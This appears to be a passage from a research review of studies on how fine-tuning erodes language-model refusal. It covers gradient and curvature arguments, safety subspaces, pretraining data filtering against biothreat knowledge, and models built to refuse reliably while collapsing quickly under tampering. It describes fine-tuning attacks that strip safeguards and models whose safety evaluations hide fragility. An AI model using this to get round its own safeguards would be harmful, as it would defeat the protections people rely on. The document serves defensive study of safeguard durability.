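The same 100 Alpaca examples did much less damage to scientific knowledge than to refusal. In models that had been trained on science questions, accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Retention of this knowledge was 0.85 and 0.95, while retention of refusal never exceeded 0.40 in the extra-trained models. The overlap explanation predicts this difference, because following Alpaca's instructions requires general knowledge but hardly ever requires a refusal.

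However, the original chat models had already scored 92.6% and 94.1% on the science questions. The test therefore compares an old, well-practised ability with recent safety training, and this difference in age could explain the gap just as well as overlap.

Palit and colleagues' work on factual recall and Hsiung and colleagues' tests of safety data suggest that overlap can also hurt. Sharing probably protects a property only when training on the new task favors keeping the shared parts working as before. To check this, one could fine-tune one copy of a model to classify requests as harmful or harmless and another to write database queries, keeping the weight changes equal in size. If overlap matters, the first copy should remain better at recognizing harm, though both copies might stop refusing harmful requests.

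### Why an unrelated update might do no harm

There is a more general argument for durability, which doesn't depend on what the property is about. Let *s*(θ) be the strength of a property in a model with weights θ. The gradient ∇*s* lists how fast *s* changes as each weight changes. For a small change Δ to the weights,

*s*(θ + Δ) ≈ *s*(θ) + ∇*s* · Δ

If Δ is orthogonal to the gradient, the dot product is zero and the property stays almost the same.

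A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, might have a refusal score whose gradient is (4, 0) everywhere. Changing the weights by (0, 0.5) then changes the score by 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0, while changing them by (−0.1, 0.5) lowers it by 0.4. Fine-tuning can change *b* by any amount without affecting the refusal score, provided that *a* stays fixed.

Fine-tuning updates can't be random with respect to safety, because they damage refusal far more than random updates to a large model would. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that if an update points in a random direction among *n* weights, about *d*/*n* of its squared length lies in any fixed set of *d* directions. With 7 billion weights and, say, 1,000 directions that affect safety, that is one part in seven million, so a random update would be nearly orthogonal to those directions.

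*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested whether a few examples with unusually harmful gradients cause the damage by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. This reduced the harm in most cases but didn't come close to preventing it. Under one method of ranking the examples, the attack success rate in three versions of Llama rose to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Under another, it rose to between 61.8% and 70.6%, and in one version the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones.

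### How curvature can undo orthogonality

Springer and colleagues argue that an update can start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then turn towards them. The two-weight model shows how. Let the loss on the new task be

*L* = −*b* + 2*ab*

Its gradient is (2*b*, −1 + 2*a*), which is (0, −1) at the starting point (0, 0). The first update therefore changes only *b*, and refusal is safe. But once *b* has grown, the term 2*ab* makes a lower *a* useful for the new task. With a step size of 0.1, training goes like this:

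| Updates | *a* | *b* | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.06 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.42 | −0.48 |

A check of the first gradient would have found no danger. A defence that removes the sensitive part of that gradient would also have had no effect, because the gradient had no such part.

For a general loss with gradient *g*, the weights after a short training time *t* have moved by

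θ(*t*) − θ(0) ≈ −*tg* + (*t*²/2)(∇*g*)*g*

The first term is the initial direction. The second is the turn, and it depends on the curvature of the new task's loss. Springer and colleagues prove that safety must degrade if three conditions hold:

1. Safety is sensitive to changes along only a few directions in weight space, and very sensitive along those.
2. The new task's gradient is at first almost orthogonal to them.
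3. The turn has a component along them of at least a certain size, γ.

They also assume that the original model is already at the best point for safety. Near that point, harm grows with the square of the distance from it. The distance along the sensitive directions grows with *t*², so the harm grows with *t*⁴, and doubling the length of a short training run multiplies the harm by 16.

The proof is a sound warning about defences that check only the first gradient. It doesn't show that fine-tuning always damages safety, because its third condition assumes the turn that causes the damage. It also covers only early training with very small steps. Damage that follows a fourth-power law starts slowly, but Qi and colleagues saw most of the loss of refusal within ten updates. That looks more like direct damage than the result of a gradual turn.

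To test parts of the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| New training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
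| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Deliberately harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The researchers estimated the sensitive directions from 100 safe answers and confirmed that there were few such directions. They then computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the final weight change lies along those directions. After full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice from the ordinary data. With LoRA, the score showed no such clear relationship with harm.

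The overlap score didn't clearly distinguish the selected Alpaca examples from ordinary data, even though these harmless examples did nearly as much damage under full fine-tuning as the bad advice did. Springer and colleagues suggest noise in their estimate or the variety of Alpaca as possible reasons.

High overlap at the end of training also fits a simpler account in which the update pointed towards the sensitive directions from the start. Distinguishing the two accounts would require measuring the turn itself, which the researchers did not do because it takes too much computation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* shows that the sensitivity of refusal can change during training. After 100 harmless examples, the sharpness of refusal in one part of the final layer had increased 11.2 times, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. But this sharpness is the curvature of safety, while Springer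 and colleagues' third condition concerns the curvature of the new task.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Anchoring a safeguard would be easier if safety had its own directions in a model's weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, looked for such directions in five models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the directions along which alignment had changed the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

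The main alignment directions preserved more of what the new data taught than random directions did, including both the improvement in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect.

They also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers. In Qwen-2.5 3B, the full update raised mathematics accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update along the top three quarters of the alignment directions gave an accuracy of 0.68 and a harmfulness score of 1.76, which is 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the increase in harmfulness. When they removed the alignment directions instead, usefulness and harmfulness fell together.

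This is fairly strong evidence against filtering updates with the alignment directions, but weaker evidence that no safety directions exist. The difference between a base model and its aligned version includes everything the model learned in post-training, such as how to hold a conversation. A small component specific to safety could easily lie outside the largest changes.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce hidden states in overlapping subspaces. This is consistent with the success of harm probes. Suppose harmless prompts have hidden states (1, 2) and (1, −2), and harmful ones have (3, 2) and (3, −2). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the subspaces overlap completely, but a threshold of 2 on the first entry separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

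In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers studied hidden states before and after a narrower kind of training, which taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests. They fitted a linear map from the old hidden states to the new ones:

new state ≈ *Wx* + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*, so the main directions of *W* − *I* show what training added. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and some of them strengthened or weakened the dominant one. In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change, and the number of directions needed to account for it peaked around layer 20.

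Refusal can have identifiable directions, but Pan and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary tasks use them too. For instance, a model needs to recognise role-play to write fiction. Some of the learned refusals also weakened when particular words were missing from the prompt.

If safety and usefulness do share directions, holding those directions fixed to protect refusal will also reduce performance on the new task, as happened with ProCon's strong penalty. Anchoring refusal in meaning could still help it last, but wouldn't isolate it from everything else the model learns.

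### Safeguards made of missing knowledge

A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can stay safe without refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which suggests removing dangerous material from the data beforehand.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

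The filtered models substantially resisted relearning over as many as 10,000 updates and about 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that people could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred updates. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The contrast is clearest with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the hidden states for dangerous material. This fits the explanation that the filtered models lack the knowledge, since Wikipedia text could repair a blocked path to knowledge but would supply few of the missing facts. The strong filter also worked by matching words, so a developer can select material by a superficial method and still get a lasting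 result.

The protection has limits. Filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering seems much less useful against tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these tendencies don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain why a refusal lasts. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 updates isn't much training, although good data for it may be expensive to assemble.

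Even for knowledge, its absence alone doesn't determine how fast a model relearns it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model outputs *abx* and has to learn to output *x*. If *a* starts at 0, the output is always zero, whatever the value of *b*. If *b* starts at 1, one update with a step size of 1 sets *a* to 1 and solves the task. If *b* also starts at 0, both gradients are zero, so the model never learns.

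Rosati and colleagues then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights in a form that left every output the same but changed how the models responded to training. After 293 updates, the original filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the original unfiltered one reached 68.9%. The rewritten filtered model reached 69.3%. When they rewrote the unfiltered model, it learned more slowly than the original filtered one.

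They call the earlier advantage an artefact of how the weights were written, which is somewhat too strong. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still trailed by 6 points after the rewriting (54.0% against 60.0%), down from about 15, although the remaining gap is uncertain with three runs per condition. Their runs were also far shorter than those of O'Brien and colleagues. They do establish that showing the information is missing does not guarantee slow relearning.

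Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reach a compatible result by studying how to keep knowledge out of a model. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and, in some models, also trained against medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained against medical knowledge needed more than 20 times as much medical text as the model that was only filtered to catch up with an unfiltered model. Both had missed the same documents, so the difference must come from the state of their weights after pretraining.

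Filtering pretraining data may initially work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering lowers performance on the unwanted subject more as models grow, up to 1.8 billion parameters. That finding concerns the safeguard's strength before tampering, and how much of the safeguard survives tampering could follow a different trend.

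### Safe answers from fragile models

A model's behaviour before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to what will last. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built three small models that refused harmful requests about as reliably as the safe models they came from. Disguised requests revealed no consistent difference between the new models and the originals. A probe trained on the originals' hidden states separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both.

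The altered models and the originals responded differently to interventions. Under a small, targeted disturbance of their hidden states, the altered models gave harmful answers to 54% to 86% of prompts, and the originals to 3% to 48%. Random disturbances of the same size rarely produced harmful answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful data, the altered ones were answering at least 80% of harmful requests by the first check, after five updates. The originals took an average of 10 to 25 updates to reach that level.

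Jiang and colleagues present this as proof that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. They ran the same kinds of test on five released models, and none of the four with safety training showed a large weakness of this sort. They also didn't test how the altered models respond to harmless fine-tuning. Still, two models with the same refusal rate and the same probe scores lost their refusals at very different speeds. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard will last has to fine-tune a copy of the model and test it again.
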